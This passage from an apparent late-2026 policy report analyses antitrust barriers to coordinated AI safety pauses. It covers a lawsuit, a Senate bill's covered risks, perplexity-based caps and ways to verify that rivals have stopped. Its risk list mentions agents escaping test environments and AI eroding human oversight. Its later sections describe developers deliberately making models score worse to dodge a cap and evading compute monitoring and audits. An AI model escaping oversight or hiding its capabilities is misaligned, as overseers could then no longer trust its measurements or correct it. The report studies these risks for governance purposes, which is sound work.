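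The argument about the waiver is fairly weak. A careful company asks whether something is lawful before doing it, and courts would discourage this if they treated the question as a confession. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have also approached Congress and federal regulators about an exemption. Critics such as Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Neither the request nor the criticism shows that the companies had already agreed to slow down.

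The plaintiffs will also have trouble showing what the companies agreed to do. Executives can endorse a rival's essay without promising to follow it, and the statements the press has quoted don't specify a model to delay, a date or a rate of progress. In his reply, Altman welcomed a "federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements", which sounds more like support for regulation than acceptance of a private deal.

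Lehane's remark is more damaging because it shows that three of the four companies had been in contact before the essay appeared. Under *Twombly*, a plaintiff needs facts that suggest an agreement, not just similar behavior, and several weeks of joint work is that kind of fact. But the companies may have spent those weeks discussing tests or security, which would usually be lawful. Lehane did not mention SpaceXAI, so the case against that company seems to depend mainly on Musk's public reply.

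Harm may be even harder to prove. If the court applied the per se rule, the plaintiffs would not have to show that the agreement damaged competition in general, but to collect damages they would still have to show that they lost money themselves.

Suppose a pause delays by two months an improvement worth $5 a month to each of 10 million subscribers. The subscribers lose $100 million, and the companies owe triple that, $300 million. These numbers are invented, and the plaintiffs would have to establish real ones for a model that nobody has released. They would need to show when it would have come out, how much better it would have been, and that the agreement, rather than a failed safety test or a shortage of chips, caused the delay. Six days after the alleged agreement, there was hardly any delay to measure. The request for a court order is easier to support, because a plaintiff seeking one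 needs to show only a threatened loss.

Press coverage as of December 5, 2026 describes no filing later than the complaint. The companies can ask the judge to dismiss it under *Twombly* before handing over internal documents. If the judge refuses, the plaintiffs' lawyers could seek emails and meeting notes from the weeks of joint work that Lehane described. Those records would be much better evidence of what the companies agreed to than anything their executives posted in September.

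## Which changes in the law are proposed, and what are the objections?

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 probably doesn't protect developers who warn others about a dangerous new capability, and an agreement to hold a model back may be illegal even if its purpose is sincere. On July 23, 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which would address both problems. The bill is modeled on the 2015 Act but would also protect some agreements to delay AI models.

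### The six covered risks

The exemption would apply only when companies are dealing with one of six risks, at any stage from a model's development to its release.

| Covered risk | A case that would probably qualify |
| --- | --- |
| China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or a company one of them controls, steals, distills or weaponizes AI in a way that seriously threatens national security | A Chinese developer copies an American model through adversarial distillation |
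| AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon | A new model gives testers real help with designing a pathogen |
| AI disrupts critical infrastructure, or makes its operators lose control, with serious effects on security or public health | Agents shut down part of a power grid |
| AI substantially reduces the ability of the people responsible for it to oversee, contain or disable it | Agents escape from a test environment |
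| AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above | A model begins to automate the research that would make its successor uncontrollable |
| AI is open to unauthorized access that creates a substantial risk of any of the above, or that benefits one of the four countries | An intruder could copy a model's internal parameters |

The list includes most of the warnings that the 2015 Act probably doesn't cover. A developer whose model had helped design a pathogen could tell its rivals without having to argue that the capability was a flaw in a computer system. But a warning about a model that is unusually good at manipulating people, or that harms its users' mental health, would qualify only if the model also created one of the listed dangers. Otherwise, companies would still have to judge the warning under the rule of reason.

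### Sharing information and help

Under the bill, companies could exchange information about a covered risk, or help each other deal with it, without notifying the government. A safety team could therefore send a warning the night it found a danger. Help includes software, hardware, data and staff, so the bill would protect a joint fix in which one developer lent another its engineers or computing power.

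The company that receives the information would have to use it for security and have "reasonable internal controls" to limit other uses. A recipient without these controls would lose the exemption, although the sender apparently would not. A startup without them would need to set them up before it could safely accept a rival's warning. The sharing clause does not protect price fixing, dividing up a market, boycotts, or exchanges of prices and costs.

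The bill would not require developers to warn anyone. The sponsors' press release, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026), quotes Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI as saying that companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent". Removing that excuse would be useful in itself, because if developers still kept capability warnings to themselves after the bill passed, rivalry would be a much more likely reason than antitrust law.

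### Agreements to delay

The bill would also protect agreements to delay or limit the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI. Before carrying out such an agreement, the companies would have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

The companies would not need the department's approval, so three developers that discovered the same danger one afternoon could send their notice that evening and stop training an hour later. By comparison, companies planning a large merger usually have to notify the government and then wait 30 days.

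The drawback of this speed is that nobody outside the companies would check the agreement before it took effect. The bill also sets no maximum length for a pause and doesn't require the companies to report when it ends. It is not entirely clear how much the companies could discuss before sending the notice. They would need to agree on what to stop, and those talks might qualify as sharing information about a risk, but a careful lawyer would want the notice sent early.

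The sponsors' press release presents the bill as a defense against Chinese espionage and doesn't mention delays. Google's statement of support is about sharing threat intelligence and working on standards. A Just Security article by two people who advised the sponsors' offices explains how a delay could also help defend against Chinese espionage. If several American developers have comparable models, a Chinese developer needs access to only one of them to copy the capability. Restricting early access to trusted customers therefore works only if all the developers do it.

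The article's other example is government testing. Several developers might be willing to give officials more than the voluntary 30 days to examine a new model, but each would worry about being the only one to wait.

Both examples concern fairly short delays before a release, but the clause would also cover an agreement by every leading developer to stop training for a year, if they could tie it to one of the six risks.

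### Proving the purpose

A company relying on the exemption in court would have to prove that it had probably acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing a covered risk, though the definition allows an insubstantial part of the action to serve other purposes.

Suppose three developers agree to hold back for six weeks any model that fails a certain biology test, and not to cut the prices of their current models during that time. They would probably lose the exemption, because the price promise protects their revenue and does nothing about the biological risk. Now suppose they agree only on the pause, but a finance director at one company writes in an email that six more weeks of selling the old model will be very welcome. The definition concerns the action's purpose, so one executive's pleasure at a side effect might not matter, though a plaintiff would certainly show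 the email to the jury.

The burden of proof makes the exemption weaker in practice than it looks. Courts can rarely determine a company's purpose until both sides have exchanged internal documents and questioned witnesses. A developer could spend years in litigation before winning, and it would risk triple damages. Its lawyers might readily approve a warning about a pathogen, because the purpose is obvious, but they would have more reason to hesitate over a pause.

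### Secret notices and injunctions

The Justice Department could use a notice only in connection with an injunction, a court order to stop the agreement. It would have to refuse Freedom of Information Act requests for the notice. Secrecy makes sense while the notice describes a danger attackers could exploit, but it has no end date, so customers might never learn that a model was late because its developer had made an agreement with competitors. A private plaintiff could presumably still demand the company's own copy, since the bill restricts only what the government does with the notice.

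The Attorney General could seek an injunction if the companies failed to prove their purpose. Even if their purpose was genuine, the Attorney General could have a court stop the agreement by showing that it was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. An American pause that let Chinese developers catch up might meet that test, because dangerous AI development by China is a covered risk. An administration that disliked slowdowns could therefore challenge almost any long pause, although it would have to persuade a judge.

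### Earlier versions and current status

In June, Representative Bob Latta tried to attach a similar exemption to a larger bill through the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It was more cautious about delays, protecting companies that exchanged information to coordinate a delay but not expressly protecting an agreement to carry one out. Companies would have had to notify the FTC as well as the Justice Department, and either agency could have removed the exemption by deciding that they were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". A developer that followed every rule could still have been open to private lawsuits if an official later disagreed with its judgment, whereas the July bill would leave the decision to a court.

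On July 13, Schiff and Banks filed their own amendment to the annual defense bill. Its wording on delays, printed in that day's Congressional Record, is nearly the same as Latta's. The Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table", which leaves it available for a later vote. The senators' separate bill, introduced ten days later, expressly allowed companies to "enter into agreements". This change is important for a coordinated pause, which depends on each developer's promise to the others.

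Latta and George Whitesides, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. House's version of the bill (2026) on the same day as the Senate's, with seven other members from both parties. The House bill went to the House Judiciary Committee, and PolicySoup (2026), a site that tracks legislation, shows that the Senate bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. In late August, FastDemocracy (2026), a similar site, listed no further action on the House bill. Neither committee appears to have voted on the proposal by December 5. If Congress does not pass it before this session ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

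The defense bill could be a quicker route, because Congress passes one every year. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year, though the headline suggests that they later lost it. In mid-October there were still two versions of the bill, one from the full House and one from a Senate committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Negotiators could therefore still put an exemption into the final text.

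Even if the bill passed this month, it would probably not help the defendants in *Buist v. Anthropic*. The bill protects delays only if a notice was sent beforehand, and there is no public evidence that anyone sent one in September.

### Other ways to make cooperation lawful

Congress could also leave antitrust law alone and rely on the agencies, the states or a government order. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, thinks developers already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The options differ mainly in who they would prevent from suing.

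| Option | Does it stop private lawsuits? | Does it stop claims under state antitrust law? | How fast is it in an emergency? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The July bill | Yes, if the company proves its purpose | Yes, where state law does not conflict with federal law | Immediate for warnings; after a notice for pauses |
| Agency guidance | No | No | Immediate once published |
| Business review letter | No | No | Usually months |
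| Informal promise not to sue | No | No | Possibly hours |
| Government-convened talks | No | No | Depends on the officials |
| State law with active supervision | Yes, for federal claims | Only in the state that passes it | Depends on the supervisor |
| Federal law ordering a pause | Yes, for obeying the order | Yes, for obeying the order | Depends on the agency |

Guidance would be the simplest to produce. In 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC asked for public comments on replacing the guidelines they had withdrawn in 2024. Just Security reports that the research organization RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and Alden Abbott of the Mercatus Center were among the commenters who asked for advice on AI security. The administration had already promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation. By early August the agencies had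 published nothing on AI security, and antitrust specialists were still asking for guidance in November.

Guidance might be enough for warnings, because the legal risk is already small and a company lawyer could point to a federal document that approved the message. It would not be enough for a pause, because the agencies cannot overrule the Supreme Court's decision in *Professional Engineers*. In cybersecurity, Congress passed the 2015 Act 20 months after the agencies' 2014 statement. If the agencies published AI guidance this month and Congress moved at the same speed, a law would follow in August 2028.

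A business review letter has similar limits but applies to a particular plan. The agencies can speed up their answers, and in March 2020 they promised to resolve requests about public health during the pandemic within seven days of receiving the necessary information. A week is too long to wait before warning a rival, but it would be fast enough for a pause whose terms the developers had already drafted.

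### A waiver, or talks with an official present

The narrow waiver Amodei asked for could be a quick promise from the Justice Department not to sue over a particular call. Like guidance, it would not stop customers or states from suing.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors to meet a threat to national defense, and gives participants a defense against federal antitrust claims and similar state ones. The Attorney General has to find that a less restrictive agreement would not achieve the same purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to bring together suppliers of medical equipment. AI developers would have to arrange such an agreement before an emergency, and the government would have to be willing to sponsor it.

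Amodei also wanted the government to mediate, and Congress could ask officials to bring companies together. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an October proposal for the standards agency NIST to help companies counter distillation and for the government to convene industry on cyber defense. An official at such talks could keep the conversation to safety and pass warnings to companies that were not invited. But the talks would not by themselves make an agreement lawful.

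### Permission from a state

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that developers do not have to wait for Congress. Their proposal relies on state-action immunity, which exempts restraints that a state imposes or authorizes from federal antitrust law. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in *Parker v. Brown* (1943), upholding a California program that kept part of the raisin crop off the market. More than 90% of the raisins went to buyers outside California, so the doctrine can apply even when most of the affected customers live elsewhere.

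Private companies qualify only if the state clearly expresses a policy of replacing competition in the area concerned and actively supervises what the companies do. A state could meet the first condition by passing a law that expressly allows AI developers to agree on safety pauses.

The supervision requirement is harder to meet. In *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance* (1992), insurers filed joint rates that took effect unless state officials objected. The Supreme Court held that the power to object was not enough and that officials had to have actually reviewed the rates. A state law modeled on the federal bill's notice procedure would therefore probably not meet the requirement. A state official would have to study each pause and be able to reject it, which requires technical staff and takes time. The state could reduce the delay by approving a detailed plan in advance and keeping a supervisor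 on call.

Other states could still apply their own antitrust laws. *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), an essay by the law professor Zephyr Teachout published by The Capitol Forum, reports that AI companies have been asking Congress to override state AI laws. If that lobbying produced a broad enough federal law, it could take away the state's power to authorize a pause.

### Ordering a pause by law

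If the government orders several developers to stop, they do not need an agreement with each other. On the day Schiff and Banks introduced their bill, other lawmakers proposed what the press called a "kill switch". *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the proposal would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The Department of Homeland Security could give this order for systems it considered capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

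Unlike an exemption, an order could bind a developer that refused to join a voluntary pause, so each company would know that its American competitors had to stop too. Developers would be protected from antitrust liability only for what the order required. If they privately agreed to wait another month after it ended, ordinary antitrust law would apply.

Officials could order a shutdown only if they knew about the danger, and a developer that expected such an order might be slower to report what its model could do. Anthropic's old safety policy had the same problem. The government would also need people who could tell within days whether a report justified stopping an industry.

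### Would an exemption protect the leaders?

Law360 reports that AI companies sought a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, and that the Trump administration called this "moat-digging". In business, a moat is a barrier that protects an established company from competitors. The leading developers could keep their positions during a slowdown and also agree on safety requirements that a smaller company can't afford.

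The July bill is narrower than the exemption Law360 describes. It would protect startups as well as the largest developers, and a company would have to show that it was not pausing to protect its position. But even a genuine safety pause can benefit the leading developer, and the bill has no safeguard against that. Congress could limit the benefit by setting a maximum length for each pause, after which the companies would have to justify a new one.

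The administration's position may suggest a compromise. It has promised to help developers act together against distillation but has criticized their wish to slow down together. Congress could pass the protection for sharing without the protection for delays. Such a law would help with warnings and joint fixes but would give developers no new protection for a coordinated pause.

According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson finds it suspicious that the companies ask for more safety regulation while also seeking an antitrust exemption to agree on limits among themselves. The two requests are compatible if the companies expect regulation to take years and want to act sooner. They would be harder to reconcile if the companies kept asking for the exemption after Congress had given an agency the power to order pauses.

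The bill would require the companies to prove their good faith, so it does not depend on trusting them. But it would give Ferguson's agency, the FTC, a smaller role than Latta's June version would have. The FTC would not receive the notices, and only the Attorney General would have the special power to stop a well-meant pause that increased risk.

### The case for keeping the law as it is

Hanley and Rao dismiss the companies' request as a ruse, but they propose their own way to structure safety talks until the federal government provides real leadership. Their view is easiest to defend for warnings, since members of the Frontier Model Forum already share jailbreaks without an exemption. It is harder to apply to a pause, because even a well-organized meeting can end in an agreement that a court would find illegal.

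Teachout argues that the companies have announced they are on course to build "illegally dangerous products" and have responded by asking for immunity from collusion laws, a regulator of their own and freedom from state laws, all of which would take AI out of the reach of ordinary law. This objection is strong against the whole package. It has less force against the July bill, which changes only antitrust law and leaves companies liable for the harm their products cause. But liability usually comes too late to replace a warning or a pause.

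Most of the antitrust specialists whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted for *The Bounds of Safety Cooperation* (2026) also opposed an exemption. The Chamber, a business lobby, asked them how the law should treat competing AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities. The most common answer was that agency guidance would be useful and a special law would not. One contributor feared that Congress would write rules that technology soon made obsolete, whereas agencies can amend or withdraw guidance. Another wanted safety regulation instead, and a third thought a standards organization could handle the coordination under existing law.

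The panel said little about warnings because it was asked about slowing down. One contributor warned that *Professional Engineers* may prevent agencies and courts from weighing safety against lost competition at all. If so, relying on guidance is risky, because a subscriber could sue over a pause the government had said it would tolerate, and win. The bill addresses this problem, but it has no expiry date that would force Congress to review it, so the worry about obsolete rules remains.

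### Safety as a cover for collusion

Another member of the panel pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), for example, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipe out of an influential fire safety code, claiming it was dangerous. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal to allow plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. A plastic pipe manufacturer sued and won an antitrust verdict, which the Supreme Court let stand.

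The steel companies used a safety standard against a competitor, not to slow down their own products. AI developers could do the same by agreeing on a test that only their own models were likely to pass. Several of these developers sell computing power to smaller AI companies, so they could try to enforce the standard by refusing to supply anyone who failed.

The bill's safeguard against this is incomplete. The press release says that the bill explicitly prohibits boycotts, price fixing and dividing up markets. In the bill's text, however, the clause on those practices limits only the exemption for sharing information and help, not the exemption for agreements to delay or limit AI. Those agreements are not restricted to the companies' own models. On a literal reading, two cloud companies could notify the Justice Department that they would stop supplying a startup whose training they considered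 dangerous, and then claim the exemption.

They would still have to prove that safety was their exclusive purpose, and the startup could sue if they failed. But the steel companies also had a safety argument, and a startup that loses its computing power may not survive until the verdict. Congress could close most of this gap by applying the boycott ban to both kinds of cooperation and protecting only limits companies place on their own models.

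## How would developers agree on when to stop, and check one another?

Even if Congress made coordinated pauses lawful, developers would still have to agree on the terms. Anthropic's June essay on AI systems that build their own successors left open what would trigger a pause, what would lift it and who would adjudicate. By early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published partial answers about what would trigger and lift a pause, but were much vaguer about who would adjudicate.

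### Four possible triggers

The most direct trigger for stopping is a test for a particular danger. The Frontier Model Forum describes one kind of test that measures how much a model helps novices attempt a simulation of the main steps in a biological attack, by comparing attempts with and without access to the model. Rivals can easily see why a bad result matters. But such a test takes time to organize, and it finds only the dangers that someone thought to look for. In 2025 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy warned that capability evaluations were not on track to fill the role given to them by policies that use them as triggers.

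Some developers have built such tests into their safety frameworks, which list in advance the abilities that would be too dangerous without better safeguards. OpenAI applied a threshold of this kind to Astra's hacking ability. Developers could agree to pause when a model crosses one of these thresholds, but each company wrote its own thresholds and judges its own models, so it could avoid a pause by not declaring that a model had crossed one.

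An incident, such as agents escaping from a test environment, is harder to deny. OpenAI stopped some of its own training after incidents in 2026. But by then the harm may already have happened, and rivals can blame one company's careless setup instead of a danger they share.

Developers could also watch for a jump in general capability, which might alert them to dangers nobody has a test for. Anthropic reports that the length of the tasks AI models can reliably complete has been doubling roughly every four months, rather than every seven as before. Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress on three of four broad measures had sped up since 2023. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, made a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. But developers usually need results from several models to establish that a trend has changed,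 and they can't tell from a higher score which new danger to prepare for.

### Perplexity as a shared limit

OpenAI has proposed perplexity as a general measure of this kind. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss is the model's average surprise at the tokens that actually come next:

loss = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(p) over N tokens

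Here p is the probability the model gave to each correct token. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

On November 22, Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use this number to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. He expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss on OpenAI's test data reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He doesn't know what those capabilities will be and admits that developers may not be testing for them, which is the best argument for a general trigger.

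Pachocki wants developers to commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. His example of such a milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how far superintelligent AI may exceed people. The limits could rise over time, but developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Downes (2026), in a short commentary of the same name, dismissed this as a fancy way of having no limits. That would be fair if each developer judged its own safeguards, but a limit that rises only when an outsider is satisfied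 would still restrain the developer.

### Did OpenAI's models make a jump?

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, used OpenAI's figures to measure how quickly pretraining had improved. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. The data cover 13 models, which OpenAI tested on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training.

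This looks like the kind of jump that a general trigger should detect, but much of the acceleration may have been one company catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of research at once. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) mentions a concern that the shape of the graph is a measurement artifact, and doubts it, but notes that the test sample was small.

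The same figures show that a trigger based on loss can miss progress. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a broad index of capability. Pretraining loss doesn't measure much of that gain because it came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing well.

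Anthropic's chief science officer replied to Pachocki on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. In Lorica's summary, developers under such a limit would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and could spend the time looking for better ways to train models.

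Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much a cap would slow progress. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the overall trend, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading developers, a year's normal progress would take about 1.9 years under a cap (1 ÷ 0.52). Ivanov treats this slowdown as the most a cap could achieve and is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' models. Those companies would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning once they could no longer improve pretraining.

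### Comparing scores and gaming them

Two developers' scores are not directly comparable because companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total surprise of 140. If one company divides the passage into 200 tokens and the other into 250, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.56. Developers could remove this difference by dividing by the number of characters instead, provided they all used the same test passage.

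Deliberate manipulation is harder to deal with. A developer under a cap would want its model to look worse than it is. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe an extremely capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any token containing that letter. An auditor would notice this trick at once but might miss a subtler one. Some cases would also be ambiguous, such as when a company starts training its models to predict several tokens at a time. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) showed mathematically in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that perplexity can be a poor basis for choosing between models even without manipulation.

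Larsen and colleagues also worry that researchers could keep finding better training methods while the cap was in force. A company that later broke the agreement, or a thief who stole the unused methods, could then advance very quickly. Larsen and colleagues still favor the proposal because it would buy time and establish a standard that developers could improve, but they would like it much more if it also restricted the buildup of unused methods.

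The exchange of figures between OpenAI and Anthropic may be more useful than the cap. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. The graph included an unreleased internal model, so OpenAI in effect publicly warned its rivals about its capabilities without revealing how it trained the model. Anthropic published comparable data within two weeks.

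### False alarms

A trigger that is right most of the time can still produce mostly false alarms. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that developers test 40 checkpoints in a year. These are versions of a model saved during training, and 2 of them are real capability jumps. The test catches 90% of the real jumps and wrongly flags 5% of the other checkpoints. On average, it gives

2 × 0.90 = 1.8 true alarms

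38 × 0.05 = 1.9 false alarms.

Slightly more than half of the alarms are false, because real jumps are so rare.

False alarms are tolerable when an alarm is only a warning. A rival that receives a false warning might spend a few days testing its own models and then go back to work. If every alarm instead stopped the whole industry for four weeks, each company would lose an average of 7.6 weeks a year to false alarms.

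With 3.7 alarms for every 1.8 real jumps, the pauses would still be worthwhile if stopping for a real jump is worth a little more than twice what a pause costs. A pause that prevented a catastrophe would be worth far more than that. But the companies would bear most of the cost, and the public would receive most of the benefit. After two or three false alarms, a company that was losing money might ignore the next one.

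Developers could send a warning after one positive result and pause only if a different test confirmed it. If the confirming test had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 1.62 true alarms and about 0.1 false ones would remain each year. The developers would miss 0.38 real jumps a year instead of 0.2. Two tests often make the same mistakes, so confirmation would remove fewer false alarms than this suggests. It would also take time, during which the developer that found the jump could hold back its own model while the others carried on.

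### What would lift a pause?

A milestone such as Pachocki's ties the end of a pause to safety, but nobody knows how long the research will take. The coordinated pausing scheme, which ends a pause when developers reach agreed safety thresholds, has the same drawback. Companies losing revenue would have a strong incentive to declare success early. A fixed period is easier to administer, but it may end before anyone has solved the safety problem.

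Amodei's November essay favors a fixed waiting period to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. His outline for legislation combines this speed limit with risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, and pacing of the frontier. It would also let the government block risky training.

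If a developer needed 120 days to build each generation, it could complete about three a year. Adding a 75-day wait to each would reduce that to fewer than two. These numbers are again invented, and the example overstates the slowdown because people and older models could keep working during the wait.

Even with such a law, someone would have to decide what counts as a much stronger model. Otherwise, a company could avoid the rule by making a series of smaller improvements, none large enough to trigger it.

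Anthropic has independently adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). The delay was not a response to a particular security incident.

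The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days may show how long one company thinks it can wait alone. However, Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of the decision. One morning's price is weak evidence, but it counts against the assumption that investors always penalize caution.

### Who decides?

Someone has to judge whether the trigger has occurred, whether a developer has manipulated its score, and whether the conditions for resuming are met. Larsen and colleagues point out that Pachocki names no adjudicator, and they want a reasonable third party to make these judgments. Karpf asks more broadly whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself.

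The companies are poor judges of one another, because a developer that is behind gains from declaring that the leader has crossed a limit. A numerical limit leaves less room for dispute than a general duty to be safe. But someone would still have to interpret the limit in ambiguous cases like those Larsen and colleagues describe, just as someone needed to declare the end of the PHP embargo.

The wording of a limit also has legal consequences. Pachocki wrote of an industry standard that developers would commit to. Kaplan summarized the proposal as something labs could adopt individually, which sounds much less like an agreement among competitors. But a company that follows only its own limit gives its rivals less assurance that it will stay stopped.

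### How could rivals check that everyone has stopped?

Each developer would want proof that the others had stopped, preferably without showing them its own research. There are four main kinds of evidence.

| Method | What it could reveal about trade secrets | How a company could evade it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside evaluators working inside the company | Almost anything, but only to a few people | Keep the forbidden project away from them |
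| Monitoring of computing use | The size and timing of training runs, and so perhaps release plans | Split up a run, rent computers through another company, or disguise training as ordinary customer use |
| Logs of training and testing | Methods, failed experiments and research priorities | Leave work out of the logs or alter them |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever an employee knows and decides to report | Tell very few people about the project |

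Evaluators offer the best combination of access and confidentiality. Amodei wants them to have access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has already begun working with some. They could confirm that a training run had stopped without telling rivals how the run worked. But Larsen and colleagues think auditors would have to read the pretraining algorithms and data to detect a manipulated perplexity score. Auditors might also have to train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Algorithms and data are among a developer's most valuable secrets, so it would probably insist on strict confidentiality.

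That confidentiality limits what everyone else can verify. METR has assessed AI progress at Anthropic, but dprkay (2026) observes in *dprkay's Shortform* that METR could share almost none of the relevant data. Rivals would have to trust the evaluators' conclusion. They would be more likely to trust it if the same organization inspected every developer, though its staff would then know several competitors' secrets.

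Monitoring computing use is less intrusive, because an inspector can tell from electricity use or chip activity that a data center is busy without seeing what researchers are working on. But the machines could be training a new model or answering customers' questions. Anthropic notes that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos and that their inputs have many other uses.

Monitoring also becomes less effective as training methods improve. Epoch AI reports that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, although the estimates are very uncertain. If it fell to a third each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched two years later with about 1.1 × 10^25. An inspector who looked only for training runs of 10^26 operations or more would miss the later model. This is a reason to limit capability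 as well as computing power.

Inspectors can use logs to check what the machines were doing. Under Amodei's proposed wait, for example, an inspector would need to know whether a new model had helped to build its successor. Anthropic already keeps some of the necessary records. It reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code it merged in May, but acknowledged gaps in its system for attributing code. A company that cannot fully trace its models' work would have trouble proving to a competitor that a particular model had done none.

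Developers could keep most logs private by giving an inspector only a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the log. The inspector would ask for the full log only in a dispute and could then check it against the fingerprint. This would expose later editing, but not work that the developer had never logged.

Whistleblowers can reveal that kind of hidden work. More than a thousand employees signed the July letter on pacing AI, so some would presumably object to a secret breach. But the number of potential witnesses may shrink. Anthropic's essay describes how AI models are taking over writing code and running experiments, so a project that once needed a hundred engineers could eventually need only a few trusted ones.

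Evading all of these checks would be harder than evading one, because a company that disguised a training run as customer traffic would also have to mislead its evaluators and keep its engineers quiet. Including foreign developers is harder. Anthropic argues that a meaningful pause would have to include well-resourced developers in several countries, and the Council on Foreign Relations describes this as an extremely complex form of arms control. The verification systems for nuclear missiles took decades to build. A short pause among American developers would need far less verification, since they are few and answer to the same courts, but it would leave foreign rivals free to continue.

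The speed of these checks matters as much as their accuracy. Monitoring equipment that is already running and evaluators who already have access could help confirm within hours that a known training run had stopped. Logs and whistleblowers can discourage cheating, but they usually expose a breach later, so they give little reassurance to a company deciding on the first night whether to stop its own work.

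## Which institutional designs would let safety teams act together within days?

Before developers can check that a rival has stopped work, their safety teams must be able to contact each other as soon as someone finds a danger. Researchers, companies and officials have proposed at least five kinds of institution that could help, and parts of all five already exist.

### Who has proposed or tried each design

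In advance, two safety teams can sign an agreement that lets them contact each other directly. OpenAI and Anthropic presumably had such terms when they tested each other's models in 2025. Felstead expects these relationships to allow deeper collaboration and more binding commitments than an industry body can offer. This design is also the quickest to set up, because the two companies need nobody else's consent.

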